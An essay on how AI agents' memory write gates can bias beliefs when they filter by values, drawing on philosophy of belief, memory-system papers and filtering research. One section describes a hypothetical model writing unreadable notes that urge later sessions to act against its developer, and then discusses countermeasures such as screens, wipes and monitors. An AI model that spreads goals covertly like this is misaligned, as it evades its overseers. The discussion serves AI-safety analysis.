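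For instance, suppose the supplier fails on 30 of 100 orders, delivering 20 late and sending the wrong goods for 10, and each failure costs the shop 100. A model in which all 30 are late deliveries is false, but it gives the correct average cost of 30 per order, so it is good enough for deciding whether to buy a backup.

Suppose the shop starts selling wedding cakes, so that receiving the wrong goods now costs it 300. The true average cost rises to 0.2 × 100 + 0.1 × 300 = 50, while the model still gives 30. A backup that costs 40 and covers both kinds of failure is now worth buying, but the agent will turn it down. This supports the second premise, because a model that is accurate only about what matters today may fail when something else matters. Grimm and colleagues show that as the sets of policies and functions grow, fewer models qualify, until only a correct model of the environment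 is left.

The choice of policies can also keep a mistake from being corrected. If an agent considers only plans that use its favourite tool, its model can be very wrong about another tool and still pass the test. That error may then be why the agent never considers the other tool.

Value equivalence lets an agent forget the difference between outcomes that it values equally, such as the two kinds of failed order before the cakes, but it doesn't let a gate change how often the agent remembers costly outcomes. The supplier's gate made the average cost look less than half of what it was, so a model built on the notes it kept fails even this lenient standard.

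### Values that nothing can correct

The third premise is that values sometimes need correcting, and that much of this correction comes from learning facts. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, gives the example of a child who becomes vegetarian after learning that meat comes from killing animals. The child may have already cared about animals, but learning this changed what that concern required. Herd expects the same of AI agents with lasting memory. An agent instructed to be helpful and honest to people would apply that instruction very differently if it concluded that "people" includes some animals or AI systems.

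If the gate filters by an agent's present values, it can exclude facts that would have revised those values. For example, the shop agent's profile includes a line about championing the deployment tool because it is open source. Suppose the makers change the licence in March and the tool is no longer open source. A gate that filters news by whether it fits the profile may drop this news. The line then stays in the profile, the gate uses it again the next time it runs, and the agent keeps championing the tool for a reason that is no longer true.

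A calculation shows how this lock-in can last. Two copies of the agent must use the same tool, which works on 60 of 100 runs. Each would favour the tool if it worked more than half the time. The first copy starts out liking the tool, and its gate keeps 90 percent of successes and 30 percent of failures. The second starts out disliking it, and its gate keeps 30 percent of successes and 90 percent of failures.

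| | Successes kept | Failures kept | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy that likes the tool | 54 | 12 | 82% |
| Copy that dislikes the tool | 18 | 36 | 33% |

Each copy's memory supports its initial preference. The second copy should change its mind by its own standard, but more runs will only make it more certain. This happens whenever a hostile gate is more likely to store a failure than a success by a factor greater than the true odds of success, which are 1.5 to 1 here.

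Some developers might welcome lock-in if the values are good. Herd describes how an agent that reflects on its values might settle into a stable set, which could be good or bad, and says it would be ideal to prevent learning that changes an agent's alignment. But such learning is hard to separate from learning that makes the agent useful. A developer who wants to protect a value can instead make the statement of that value read-only and still let the agent's memory hold evidence about how well the value is working.

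A follower of David Hume would object to the premise. On Hume's view, an agent can use facts to find better ways to get what it wants, but no belief can by itself create or remove a basic desire. Others think beliefs and desires are much closer. *Desiring, Valuing and Believing Good* (2012) grants that believing it would be good for something to happen is probably not quite the same as desiring it, but finds that the two can seem to blur into each other.

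David Lewis argued that a precise version of this closeness, the *desire-as-belief* thesis, conflicts with decision theory. The thesis holds that a rational agent desires a proposition A exactly as much as it believes A to be good. Jeffrey's formula defines the desirability of A on the assumption that A is true, so learning that A is true shouldn't change its desirability. If desire is belief in goodness, learning A shouldn't change the belief that A is good either.

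But learning A sometimes has to change the probability that A is good. Suppose A and "A is good" are independent and each has a probability of 1/2, so the four combinations of true and false are equally likely. The agent then learns that at least one of the two is true. Three combinations remain, and A is good in two of them, so the probability that A is good is now 2/3. If the agent next learns A, two combinations remain, and A is good in one of them, so the probability drops to 1/2. The thesis would require the desirability of A to drop as well, when it should have stayed the same.

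Lewis's critics have found ways to keep a link between desire and belief. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposes that a rational agent desires things according to their expected goodness, and argues that this is consistent with decision theory. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, avoid Lewis's result by letting what is good depend partly on the agent's own state of mind. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* also finds that desire can follow expected goodness, as long as the content of claims about value isn't fixed.

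In all of these proposals, beliefs about what is good shape desires, but none treats a desire as evidence for a belief. They therefore don't support selection by outcome. If anything, they strengthen the third premise, because an agent whose desires follow expected goodness needs fair evidence about what is good. A gate that keeps only what agrees with the agent's value profile would protect old opinions from new evidence. The proposals do support selection by subject, with room in memory for both notes that support the agent's values and notes that challenge them.

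### Reinforcement in the wrong place

Scott Alexander's blog post *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* offers an explanation of why people are so bad at keeping beliefs and desires apart, even though doing so is useful. Someone who visits a place full of lions and gets mauled should become less inclined to make such plans, because ordinary reinforcement makes actions that turn out badly less likely. But seeing a lion is also unpleasant. If the visual part of the brain learned in the same way, it would learn not to recognise lions, and the person would fail to avoid the next one. Alexander therefore suggests that reward trains the parts of the brain that control behaviour, but not those that work out what is there.

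Some activities involve both beliefs and desires. Turning one's head to find out whether a yellowish blob is a lion informs a belief, but it is also an act that can have an unpleasant result. Most people would look, yet many of them put off opening their accounts when they suspect that they owe tax. Alexander speculates that the brain handles unfamiliar matters like taxes partly with machinery that reward can train. That machinery could teach people not to check their accounts, though it couldn't convince them that they had paid.

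Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Valence Series 3: Valence and Beliefs*, describes the same leak in more detail. In his account, the brain's world model learns by predicting sensory input and correcting its errors, which limits wishful thinking. Someone who opens an empty wallet learns that it's empty, however much they hoped for cash. But people choose where to look, what to read and whom to talk to, so their desires can bias their beliefs by affecting what evidence the world model receives, even if it learns from that evidence without bias.

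Byrnes extends this to thinking. Imagining how to open a coconut is pleasant because each idea raises the prospect of eating the coconut. Imagining how one's own invention might fail is unpleasant, so people tend to stop early or never start. Few people deceive themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, since they would get wet the next time it rained. Motivated reasoning is more common in politics, where a false belief seldom directly harms the person who holds it. Rigoli's *Bayes or Pascal?* treats motivated reasoning more as part of how beliefs are formed than as a failure to keep desires out of them. Its model adds utility to Bayesian belief formation, so that motivated reasoning resembles an unconscious decision.

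A write gate selects what an agent remembers, much as the choice of where to look selects what it sees. If developers reward the gate whenever the owner is pleased with the agent's next reply, it may learn to drop bad news, just as a visual system rewarded for pleasant sights would learn to miss lions. Developers could instead reward the gate for how well the kept notes predict later events. A gate that kept only successes would then score poorly when a deployment failed.

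Rewarding notes for later success can also preserve useless ones. In John Holland's classifier systems, an early approach to machine learning, rules passed credit to one another for helping to produce good results. Some rules gained credit by activating useful rules without contributing anything themselves. A cheerful but useless note could survive in the same way if the gate credits every note that was in the context window when a task went well.

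Byrnes doubts that designers can completely remove the influence of desire on belief. If an AI system can choose what to study and how to direct its own thinking, some of those choices will spare it unwelcome conclusions. If it can't, he expects it to be much less capable. He bases this on how he thinks such systems will work, and he marks it as a guess. But language-model agents already decide what to search for and which files to open, so they could avoid unwelcome conclusions in the same way.

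As a remedy, he suggests learned habits, such as deliberately looking for ways a plan could fail. An agent with these habits still chooses its questions according to its goals, but it looks for unwelcome answers as well as welcome ones. This degree of separation is realistic, and a gate can achieve it by choosing subjects according to the agent's goals and then treating welcome and unwelcome answers alike.

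### Separate stores for facts and opinions

One recent memory system tries to build the separation into its storage. Latimer, Boschi and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight is 20/20*, divide an agent's memory into four networks:

- *world*, for facts about the outside world
- *experience*, for what the agent itself has done
- *opinion*, for the agent's judgements, each with a confidence between 0 and 1
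- *observation*, for neutral summaries of people and things, drawn from the facts

The agent also has a profile that rates its scepticism, literalism and empathy from 1 to 5, and a "bias strength" from 0 to 1 that sets how much the profile influences its opinions. In one example, two agents have the same facts about remote work. The trusting, empathetic one concludes that remote work is good because it gives people flexibility, while the sceptical, detached one concludes that it puts consistent performance at risk. The facts stay in a separate network, where a user can compare them with either opinion.

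The system, Hindsight, performs well on tests of memory. A 20-billion-parameter model answered 83.6 percent of LongMemEval questions correctly with Hindsight, compared with 39.0 percent when it had the whole conversation history in its context. But we can learn little from these results about whether the separation keeps values out of the facts, because Latimer and colleagues compared whole memory systems. They also set the profile to neutral and the bias strength to 0.2, since the tests were about factual recall.

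At Hindsight's write gate, a language model extracts two to five facts from each conversation and decides which of the four networks each one belongs in. The model's instructions call for every detail and don't mention the agent's profile, so this step isn't designed to filter by values. But anything the model leaves out is missing from all four networks.

Suppose a designer put a value filter like the supplier's gate in front of Hindsight. The world network would receive 63 accurate notes of orders that arrived on time and 9 of orders that didn't. Hindsight would correctly label them all as facts. A summary based on them would contain no opinions but would still make the supplier look far too reliable. The label might make matters worse by giving a user more confidence in a biased sample.

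The error would carry over into the opinion network. Hindsight raises an opinion's confidence by one fixed step when a new fact supports the opinion, and lowers it by two steps when a new fact contradicts the opinion. Suppose the opinion "this supplier is reliable" starts at a confidence of 0.5, the step is 0.01, and successes and failures arrive evenly mixed. The full record of 100 orders raises the confidence by 70 steps and lowers it by 60, so it ends at 0.60. The filtered record raises it by 63 steps and lowers it by 18, so it ends at 0.95.

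Even without a filter, the rule's confidence isn't a calibrated probability that the next order will arrive on time. It keeps rising as long as fewer than one fact in three contradicts the opinion, so 500 orders with a true failure rate of 30 percent would take it to 1.

The neutral summaries can also lose information about how often things happen. Hindsight instructs the model to note the most recent or best-supported fact when facts conflict. That is sensible for a birthplace or a job title, but for a supplier that is usually on time, it could produce the summary "delivers on time" and leave out the late deliveries. Some orders arrive on time and others arrive late, and the agent needs to know how common each is.

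Separate stores protect facts from one kind of interference, because an agent with a strong profile can form a biased opinion without overwriting the evidence. A later reader with a different profile can then start from the same facts. This works only if the designer applies the profile after the facts are stored.

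## When a value-based filter may be justified

An agent can have a good reason to forget something true. If a customer asks a shop to delete their address, the shop should do so, even if its agent could forecast delivery times better with the address on file. A value motivates this deletion, but the deletion needn't give the agent false beliefs. Forgetting for other reasons does more damage, and in some of those cases a milder measure would work just as well.

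### Personal data

People have an interest in controlling what others know about them, and European data protection law gives them a right, with exceptions, to make companies erase their data. This interest applies even to accurate, useful data. *Authority Before Utility* (Shu, 2026) therefore separates how useful a record would be from whether the agent may use it.

Removing forbidden records before ranking the rest by usefulness avoids two problems with subtracting a fixed penalty from their scores. First, a very useful forbidden record can still outrank a permitted one. If usefulness runs from 0 to 1 and the penalty is 0.6, a forbidden record that scores 0.95 ends up at 0.35, ahead of a permitted one at 0.30. Second, if someone later changes the scale to run from 0 to 10, the same penalty hardly matters.

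Shu compared removal with the best of ten penalties, using the model Qwen3-8B and questions about information that users had since changed or deleted. The answers contained none of the old values with removal and about 29 percent of them with the penalty. Recall of current information was also slightly better with removal. However, the test put the penalty at a disadvantage. Each question had only about 12 candidate notes on average and the prompt had room for 12, so the penalty could often change only the order of the notes.

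Deleting a note may not remove its information, since summaries and copies can still contain it. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes checks before an agent merges notes into long-term memory, partly to keep sensitive details from becoming fixed there. The framework is conceptual, and the paper reports no experiment. Without such checks, an agent has to find and rewrite every summary that used the deleted note to remove its information.

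Erasure usually leaves the agent's beliefs incomplete rather than corrupt, but it can bias them if the people who ask for it had different experiences from the rest. Suppose 100 of the shop's 1,000 customers received a late parcel. If 30 percent of those customers ask for deletion, and only 2 percent of the others do, the agent has 70 records of late parcels and 882 of on-time ones. It will estimate that about 7 percent of parcels arrive late, when the true rate is 10 percent. The same thing can happen if the shop asks for consent before storing anything and unhappy customers refuse more often.

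The shop can avoid this error by adding each delivery to an anonymous tally before it deletes the customer's record. A tally for a very small group may still identify someone, so the shop should count over large groups. But a milder measure, such as keeping the address in a locked file, can't replace deletion when the customer has asked the shop to erase it.

### Hazardous knowledge

In *Information Hazards* (2011), philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He gives the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen as an example. A general idea can also be hazardous, even without the details. Drawing attention to information that is already public can be hazardous too, because it saves an attacker from having to search for it. Bostrom catalogues these harms without weighing them against the benefits of knowledge.

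Many hazards in an agent's memory come from other people reading the file. Suppose the shop's agent discovers a flaw in the payment page. It needs to remember the flaw until someone fixes it, but it can leave the step-by-step instructions for exploiting it in a secure system instead of a memory file that an attacker might copy.

Some information can bias the judgement of people who know it. Bostrom mentions drug trials in which, for this reason, neither doctors nor patients know who received the real drug. The shop could likewise hide the names of deployment tools while its agent grades their runs, then restore the names afterwards. This value-based restriction is meant to improve accuracy, and it keeps both successes and failures in the record.

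For the most dangerous subjects, developers may want a model never to learn the material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with facts related to biological weapons. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (short pieces of text). Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which was 8 to 9 percent of documents. A less strict filter used a classifier to review the flagged documents in the last phase of training, and kept nearly half of them.

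The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly. Guessing would score about 25 percent on either weapons test.

| Test | No filter | Blunt filter | Gentler filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-related biology, choosing from a list | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Weapons-related biology, rating each answer separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| General knowledge in 57 subjects | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
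| Everyday physical reasoning | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| Last word of a passage | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |
| Plausible continuation of a scene | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |

The filtered models lost most of the targeted knowledge and kept nearly everything else that these tests measure. O'Brien and colleagues caution that removing so much text may also have effects that standard tests miss. The models still resisted relearning the missing material after 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of it, while earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps.

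The filtered models still answered well when researchers supplied a passage that contained the answer. A memory file could therefore undo a training filter, because a model whose agent saves a passage about pathogens and later retrieves it can use that passage almost as if its training data hadn't been filtered. But a model that doesn't know a field may be worse at finding the right passage, as human novices are. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports no direct test of this in large models.

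Developers choose a training filter once and apply it mostly to other people's writing, and restoring the missing knowledge takes more training. A write gate, by contrast, acts every day on the agent's own experience, so its errors can affect what the agent does and records next. However, a program can control who reads a memory file, while nobody can restrict access to a single fact in a model's weights. For models whose weights stay private, O'Brien and colleagues suggest leaving hazardous facts out of the training data and putting them in a database that the model can search only when it is working for a trusted user.

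O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false information about the hazardous subject. This worked no better than filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' scores on the weapons tests. They suspect the false documents still made the models familiar enough with biology to guess well. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* also notes that editing one belief can have ripple effects on others. These results favour leaving a gap over planting a convenient falsehood, and a gate that keeps only the welcome answers in effect plants one.

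Filtering seems to work less well on behaviour than on knowledge. Models whose training data contained less toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on knowledge because precise facts come from few documents, while a model can be rude without knowing anything precise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds filtering more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. An agent whose memory contains no examples of bad behaviour may therefore still behave badly.

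### Unwanted goals in memory

A note can contain a goal as well as facts, and later sessions may adopt that goal. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* describes a hypothetical model that occasionally objects to how its developer treats AI systems. Usually this leads only to a small, odd choice. In a few sessions, though, the model writes a note, in a form people can't read, urging later sessions to do something about the treatment. Over time the concern could grow into a reason to act against the developer.

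An agent with a long-term goal in one session has a reason to pass that goal on to later sessions, while an agent focused only on its current task has no reason to influence them. Selection may therefore spread long-term goals even if they are rare at first. Tests before release could miss such goals because they would become common only after months of accumulated notes. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calls this risk speculative and knew of no clear example when it published the argument.

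A goal can spread between sessions through their notes, much like an infection. If each affected session passes the goal to 1.5 later sessions on average, one case becomes about 58 after ten rounds. If a screen catches half of the notes that transmit it, the average falls to 0.75 and the goal dies out. In this simple model, a screen can stop the spread even if it misses some of these notes, so it doesn't have to reject every suspicious one. If the sessions learned to disguise their notes, the screen would catch fewer than this calculation assumes.

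Screening still loses some accurate information. If ten of 10,000 notes carry an unwanted goal, a screen that flags 90 percent of those and 2 percent of the rest will flag nine bad notes and about 200 harmless ones. The harmless notes it flags are unlikely to be a random sample, because a note that the owner's refund rule upset a customer looks more like disloyalty than a note that the customer was satisfied. If the rule upset 40 of 100 customers and the screen drops half of the complaints, the agent will estimate that the rule upsets 25 percent of customers (20 of 80) instead of 40 percent.

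A milder screen would check only a note's instructions to later sessions, not its factual claims. It would keep "The refund rule upset this customer" and block "Later sessions should work around the refund rule". This wouldn't prevent every change in values. As Herd pointed out, facts alone can change what an agent thinks its values require. But a screen that also blocked those facts would stop the agent from correcting its mistakes.

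Other measures have different drawbacks. Wiping the memory at regular intervals removes good and bad notes alike, so it doesn't bias the agent, but the agent has to learn everything again. With several separate memories, a lesson in one doesn't reach the others. A second copy of the model with no long-term memory can monitor the agent without removing any of its knowledge, though the monitor may not know enough to recognise a harmful action. Redwood Research thinks such a monitor, repeated audits and asking the model to look for signs of spread could remove much of the risk while only slightly reducing what the agent can do.

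### Forgetting bad news to stay motivated

Good's theorem, that free evidence never makes a good reasoner expect to do worse, can fail for someone who expects their willpower to weaken. Bénabou and Tirole (2002), in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, model a person who first gets news about their own ability and later decides whether to make an effort. The effort costs c and succeeds with probability θ, which is the person's ability. Success brings a reward V after a delay. When the time comes to work, the person gives the delayed reward only a fraction β of the weight it had in advance. Leaving out ordinary discounting, the two points of view are:

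in advance, the effort is worth making if θV > c

when the time comes, the person makes it only if βθV > c

Suppose V is 100, c is 30 and β is one half. In advance, the person wants to try if their ability is above 0.3, but later they will try only if they believe it is above 0.6. Their ability is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5, and they receive bad news if it is 0.5. If they remember the news, they try only when their ability is 0.9, and gain 30 on average. If they always forget bad news, they know that remembering none is not evidence about their ability, so they estimate it at 0.7, the average of the two values. They then try every time and gain 40 on average. Forgetting raises their average gain even though they correctly account for it.

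Forgetting does harm when the task is slightly harder. If the effort counts as a loss of 40, the person will try only if they believe their ability is above 0.8. If they remember bad news, they try when their ability is 0.9 and gain 25 on average. If they suppress it, they can't tell whether they had good news or forgot bad news, so they always estimate their ability at 0.7, never try and gain nothing.

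How far the person can trust an empty memory depends on how much they forget. If q is the chance that there was no bad news, and λ now stands for the chance of remembering bad news, then

P(no bad news, given that none is remembered) = q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − λ))

At q = 0.5, this is 1 with perfect recall, 2/3 if the person forgets half of the bad news, and 1/2 if they forget all of it.

The person in the harder example would still be tempted to forget. If they usually remembered bad news, they would trust an empty memory, so forgetting once would get them to try at an ability of 0.5, which is worth 50 − 40 = 10 from the earlier point of view. This temptation makes the honest habit hard to sustain, and the forgetful habit leaves them with nothing. Bénabou and Tirole conclude that some people would do better to commit to honesty in advance. They quote Charles Darwin, who immediately wrote down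 any fact that went against his results because he had found that he forgot such facts more easily than favourable ones.

An artificial agent easily meets one of the model's conditions, since it can control what it remembers. It is doubtful that it meets the others, which are later giving up on tasks it had good reason to want done and trying harder when it thinks its chances are better. Some agents may do both, but their designers have a more direct remedy than false confidence. They can tell the agent to make three attempts before it stops, or have another program decide when to stop. People manage their own beliefs partly because they can't change their motives as easily.

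Even when distorting memory is useful, it is uncertain whether an agent should forget its failures or its successes. Bénabou and Tirole show that when a person only has to reach a pass mark, confidence can make them slack off, so they may benefit from forgetting their successes. If old failures do discourage an agent, its designer can leave them out of the context window while it works and restore them when it has to forecast, which keeps the agent motivated without discarding the evidence.

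### Clifford and James on believing without evidence

Bénabou and Tirole open with a quotation from William James, who thought that faith in one's own success could help bring it about. In a well-known example, a climber in the Alps has to make a dangerous leap to safety. If climbers who trust themselves succeed 90 percent of the time and those who doubt themselves succeed 40 percent, then a climber who expects a 90 percent chance and one who expects a 40 percent chance would both be right. The climber may as well choose confidence, since it improves the odds without making the expectation less accurate.

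James was defending such choices against the mathematician W. K. Clifford, whose 1877 essay *The Ethics of Belief* argues that it is always wrong to believe something on insufficient evidence. Clifford describes a shipowner who doubts that his old ship is safe to carry emigrants. The owner talks himself out of his doubts by thinking of the ship's many safe voyages, and collects the insurance when it sinks. Clifford thinks the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because he gained his confidence by stifling his doubts. Clifford also thinks no belief is entirely private, since careless believing weakens the habit of testing beliefs, on which everyone depends.

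In *The Will to Believe* (1896), James replied that avoiding error is only one aim, and that someone who refuses to risk being wrong will miss some truths. A person who demands proof of friendship before showing any trust may never make a friend. But James defended believing without proof only when the choice is live, unavoidable and important, and evidence can't settle it.

Because of this limit, James's argument gives little support to a gate that drops bad news. Evidence can settle how often a deployment tool fails, and the gate discards that evidence. James's climber has no reason to forget anything either, because a full record of confident and doubtful leaps is the best argument for confidence. Clifford's objection is more direct, since the gate suppresses the agent's notes as the shipowner suppressed his doubts. James and Clifford disagree about what to believe when the evidence runs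 out, but neither defends discarding it.

### Beliefs about people

Some philosophers argue that a belief can wrong a person even when the evidence supports it. Tamar Gendler discusses an evening when a white woman handed the historian John Hope Franklin her coat check at his club in Washington. Franklin had been the club's first black member, and nearly all of its attendants were black. The woman's guess that he was an attendant was insulting, even though black men at the club were more often attendants than members.

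Gendler's *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias* (2011) argues that people who reject their society's racial categories either fail to take in some information about how traits are distributed between groups, which makes them less accurate, or take it in and have to make an effort to suppress the associations it brings. Puddifoot (2019) describes the same apparent conflict, in which people who respond to others as equals may make judgements that don't reflect real differences between groups. *Moral Obligation and Epistemic Risk* disputes Gendler's "sad conclusion" that nobody in such a society can be both rational and fair.

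An agent can leave group membership out of its memory without forming false beliefs. Suppose the shop sells on credit to equal numbers of customers in two neighbourhoods, and 10 percent pay late in one and 4 percent in the other. Without the neighbourhood on record, the agent will expect 7 percent of customers to pay late, which is right on average, though it can't tell the neighbourhoods apart. But if a gate drops late payments from the first neighbourhood until both rates appear to be 4 percent, the agent's forecast for the whole shop will be too low.

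Never storing the neighbourhood also creates a moral problem, because the agent can't notice if the courier neglects one neighbourhood. In *Stereotyping, Rationality, & the Cognitive Architecture of Virtue*, on The Brains Blog, the philosopher Alex Madva similarly argues that someone who knew nothing of stereotypes couldn't recognise when they were being used to wrong a person. Yet the worry behind Gendler's dilemma is that this knowledge can itself do harm. Madva's *Virtue, Social Knowledge, and Implicit Bias* discusses evidence that people who know more about stereotypes tend to have stronger implicit biases.

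*Implicit racial bias and epistemic pessimism* proposes a solution in which information stays in memory but isn't always active. People can arrange their surroundings so that a biasing association doesn't come to mind when it would do harm. This is easier for an AI agent, because a program can hide the neighbourhood when the agent decides on credit and show it when the agent checks the courier's performance. Other details, such as a surname, may still reveal the neighbourhood, so the program would have to hide those too. The restriction should depend on the decision, because a doctor who ignored ancestry altogether could be slower to recognise sickle-cell disease, which is much more common in some populations than in others.

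Defenders of moral encroachment argue for a different kind of restraint. Rima Basu argues that a belief can itself wrong someone, as when a waiter assumes that a black diner will tip badly, and that such beliefs need more evidence than harmless ones. Renée Jorgensen Bolinger focuses on accepting a generalisation, which means treating it as settled when deciding how to act towards someone. On her view, a person may think a claim highly probable and still have no right to treat it as settled.

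Critics reply that ordinary standards of evidence can explain what is wrong in many of these cases. Georgi Gardiner argues that people who hold racist beliefs have typically misjudged their evidence, so the standard need not include moral considerations. The coat-check story partly supports this. Every attendant at the club wore a uniform, so the woman had much better evidence than Franklin's race and ignored it.

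The dispute matters less for an agent's memory than it may seem. On Basu's or Bolinger's view, the agent shouldn't record "This customer will pay late" based on a neighbourhood's average. Gardiner's view often leads to the same conclusion, because the average is weak evidence about one customer. The agent can leave the question open until it has evidence about that person, without changing the record of what anyone paid.

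### What the sound cases share

A value-based filter is easier to defend if it excludes a subject rather than certain answers about it, leaves a trace so that a reader knows something is missing, and restricts the use of a record while keeping it in storage. It is also easier to defend if someone other than the agent sets it.

| Filter | Subjects, not answers | Leaves a trace | Use, not storage | Set by someone else |
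|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing personal data on request | usually | possibly | no | yes |
| Removing a hazardous subject from training data | yes | if developers describe it | no | yes |
| Stopping notes that urge unwanted goals | no | if reviewers keep a log | possibly | yes |
| Hiding group membership in some decisions | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Forgetting bad news to stay motivated | no | no | no | no |

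The first test protects accuracy the most, as the example of the supplier's gate showed. A filter that blocks notes urging unwanted goals fails this test but still seems right, because these notes are instructions to later sessions, not answers to factual questions. Removing them doesn't change how often anything appears to have happened.

Traces of removed material are useful, but they can also do harm. A marker that names the customer who asked for erasure defeats the purpose of the erasure, and a conspicuous gap can attract attention. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A trace should therefore describe the kind of material removed without revealing its content. Developers of leading models haven't always disclosed even that much. When O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025, several developers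 had mentioned filtering their training data for harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how much.

Restricting the use of a stored fact works only while someone controls access to it. When a company releases a model's weights, anyone can remove the program that blocks access to a hazardous fact, so leaving the fact out of training may be the only restriction that lasts. Restricting use is also not enough when someone asks for their personal data to be erased, because to them the storage itself is harmful.

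The fourth test stops the agent's wishes from shaping the rule, but someone else's wishes still can. Who sets a filter matters less than whether they gain from the beliefs it produces. If the company that sells the deployment tool also designed the shop's write gate, it would have its own reason to drop failures. Darwin set his own rule, but it was a good one because it worked against what he hoped to find.

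Information that an agent obtained wrongly is a harder case. Suppose the shop's agent opens a supplier's private messages by mistake and finds that the supplier has been hiding delays. The agent should probably discard what it read, as a court may exclude an illegally obtained confession even if it is true. This rule depends only on how the agent got the information, but people are more likely to keep bad news private, so the rule will remove more bad news than good. The agent's opinion of the supplier may then be too high, and the agent should be less confident in it than its remaining notes alone would justify.

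## How to detect and repair a distorted memory

Suppose the shop's agent wants to check whether it has judged its supplier too favorably. Its memory file contains 63 notes of orders that arrived on time and 9 of orders that didn't. Every note is accurate, no two notes conflict, and nothing shows that 21 failures are missing. Rereading the file can only confirm the agent's belief that the failure rate is 12.5 percent, when the true rate is 30 percent. To find the error, the agent needs evidence that didn't pass through the gate.

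### Why omissions are hard to spot

Language models often miss omissions even when they have the full text for comparison. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models by giving them a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, then asking which lines were missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the two best models, had an average F1 score of 69.6 percent, and no model scored above 40 percent on changes to computer code. When foreign lines were inserted into poems instead, the three models tested found nearly all of them.

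More recent studies find the same problem. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, asked models to check notes of medical consultations against the transcripts. Across eight variants of the task, the models rated a note with an added or altered fact below the correct version in 79 to 94 percent of pairs. When the note was missing a fact, they did so in only 50 to 63 percent of pairs, where guessing would give 50. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, found that models reviewing answer keys noticed wrongly added items six to seven times as often as wrongly omitted ones.

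Fox and colleagues suggest that an omission gives a model no text to examine. Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. But the more sensitive of two such methods caught only 36.9 percent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2 percent of complete ones. An agent that has only its filtered notes can't use these methods because it has no transcript to list facts from.

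### A random sample from outside the gate

One test is to save some observations before the gate filters them. A program picks one order in ten at random and copies the result to a separate file. After 1,000 orders, this file holds about 100 results, of which about 30 percent are failures, compared with 12.5 percent in the agent's own store. The sample's standard error, the typical size of its chance error, is about 4.6 percentage points, so chance would hardly ever produce this 17.5-point gap. After only 100 orders, the sample would contain about ten results and have a standard error of 14.5 points, too large to reveal the bias.

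The program can also check which of the sampled orders reached the agent's store. If the store has notes on 63 of 70 sampled successes and 9 of 30 sampled failures, the retention probabilities are about 0.9 and 0.3.

If the sample and the store show the same rate, the gate probably isn't selecting by that outcome, although a small sample can miss a slight bias or a rare kind of failure. If the rates differ, the gate may be keeping more notes about standard orders than about custom ones, so the comparison should cover each type separately. The model that writes the notes may also have recorded late deliveries as on time, so the program should save the raw delivery data, not the model's account of it. Even if the gate does keep some outcomes more often than others, the agent's values may not be the cause, because a gate that favours novelty can have the same effect.

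Medical researchers have used a complete outside record in the same way. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires drug companies to register every trial they intend to use to get a drug approved, but journals publish only some of these trials. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases* (de Vries, Roest and colleagues, 2018) compared the two records for 105 antidepressant trials. Journals had published 52 of the 53 trials that the FDA considered positive, but only 25 of the other 52. Ten of those 25 looked positive in print because the articles had omitted or demoted the main result. Without the FDA's reviews, readers of those articles could not have known that the ten trials had failed.

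A positive trial was therefore about twice as likely to be published as a negative one, a milder bias than the supplier's gate produced. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) found that journals still exaggerated the benefit of newer antidepressants, with an effect size of 0.29 where the FDA's data gave 0.24. The exaggeration had been twice as large for older drugs. Psychotherapy has no comparable registry, and de Vries and colleagues found such biases harder to detect there.

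### Two copies with opposite profiles

To test whether an agent's values caused a distortion, a researcher can give two copies of the agent opposite value profiles. The researcher records 100 deployments and replays them to both copies, so that neither can change the results by being more careful. Each copy's gate builds its own store. A fresh session of each copy then estimates the chance that a particular deployment run by someone else will succeed. The researcher should repeat the whole procedure several times, because a language model's answers vary from run to run.

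If the forecasts differ, the researcher can swap the stores to find out why. In the earlier example of a tool that works on 60 of 100 runs, the notes of the copy that liked it suggested a success rate of 82 percent, and those of the copy that disliked it suggested 33 percent. Suppose each copy also shades its forecast by five points to suit its profile. The forecasts would then be:

| | Notes from the copy that likes the tool | Notes from the copy that dislikes it | Full log |
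|---|---|---|---|
| Reader that likes the tool | 87% | 38% | 65% |
| Reader that dislikes the tool | 77% | 28% | 55% |

In this invented case, changing the notes moves a forecast by 49 points, while changing the reader's profile moves it by 10, so a better gate would help far more than an instruction to read the notes impartially.

If the two copies agree, the profile probably has little effect on this forecast, but both copies may still be wrong. For example, both gates might keep mostly records of damage. The researcher should also compare the forecasts with the true success rate.

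The profiles can confound the result. A line such as "This tool never lets me down" is evidence of reliability, so the profile should give a reason for the preference that is unrelated to reliability, such as the tool's licence. A third copy with a neutral profile can show how much of the effect comes from prominence alone. The replay also excludes some real effects of a preference, because an agent could stop using a tool and therefore stop learning about it, but the copies can't.

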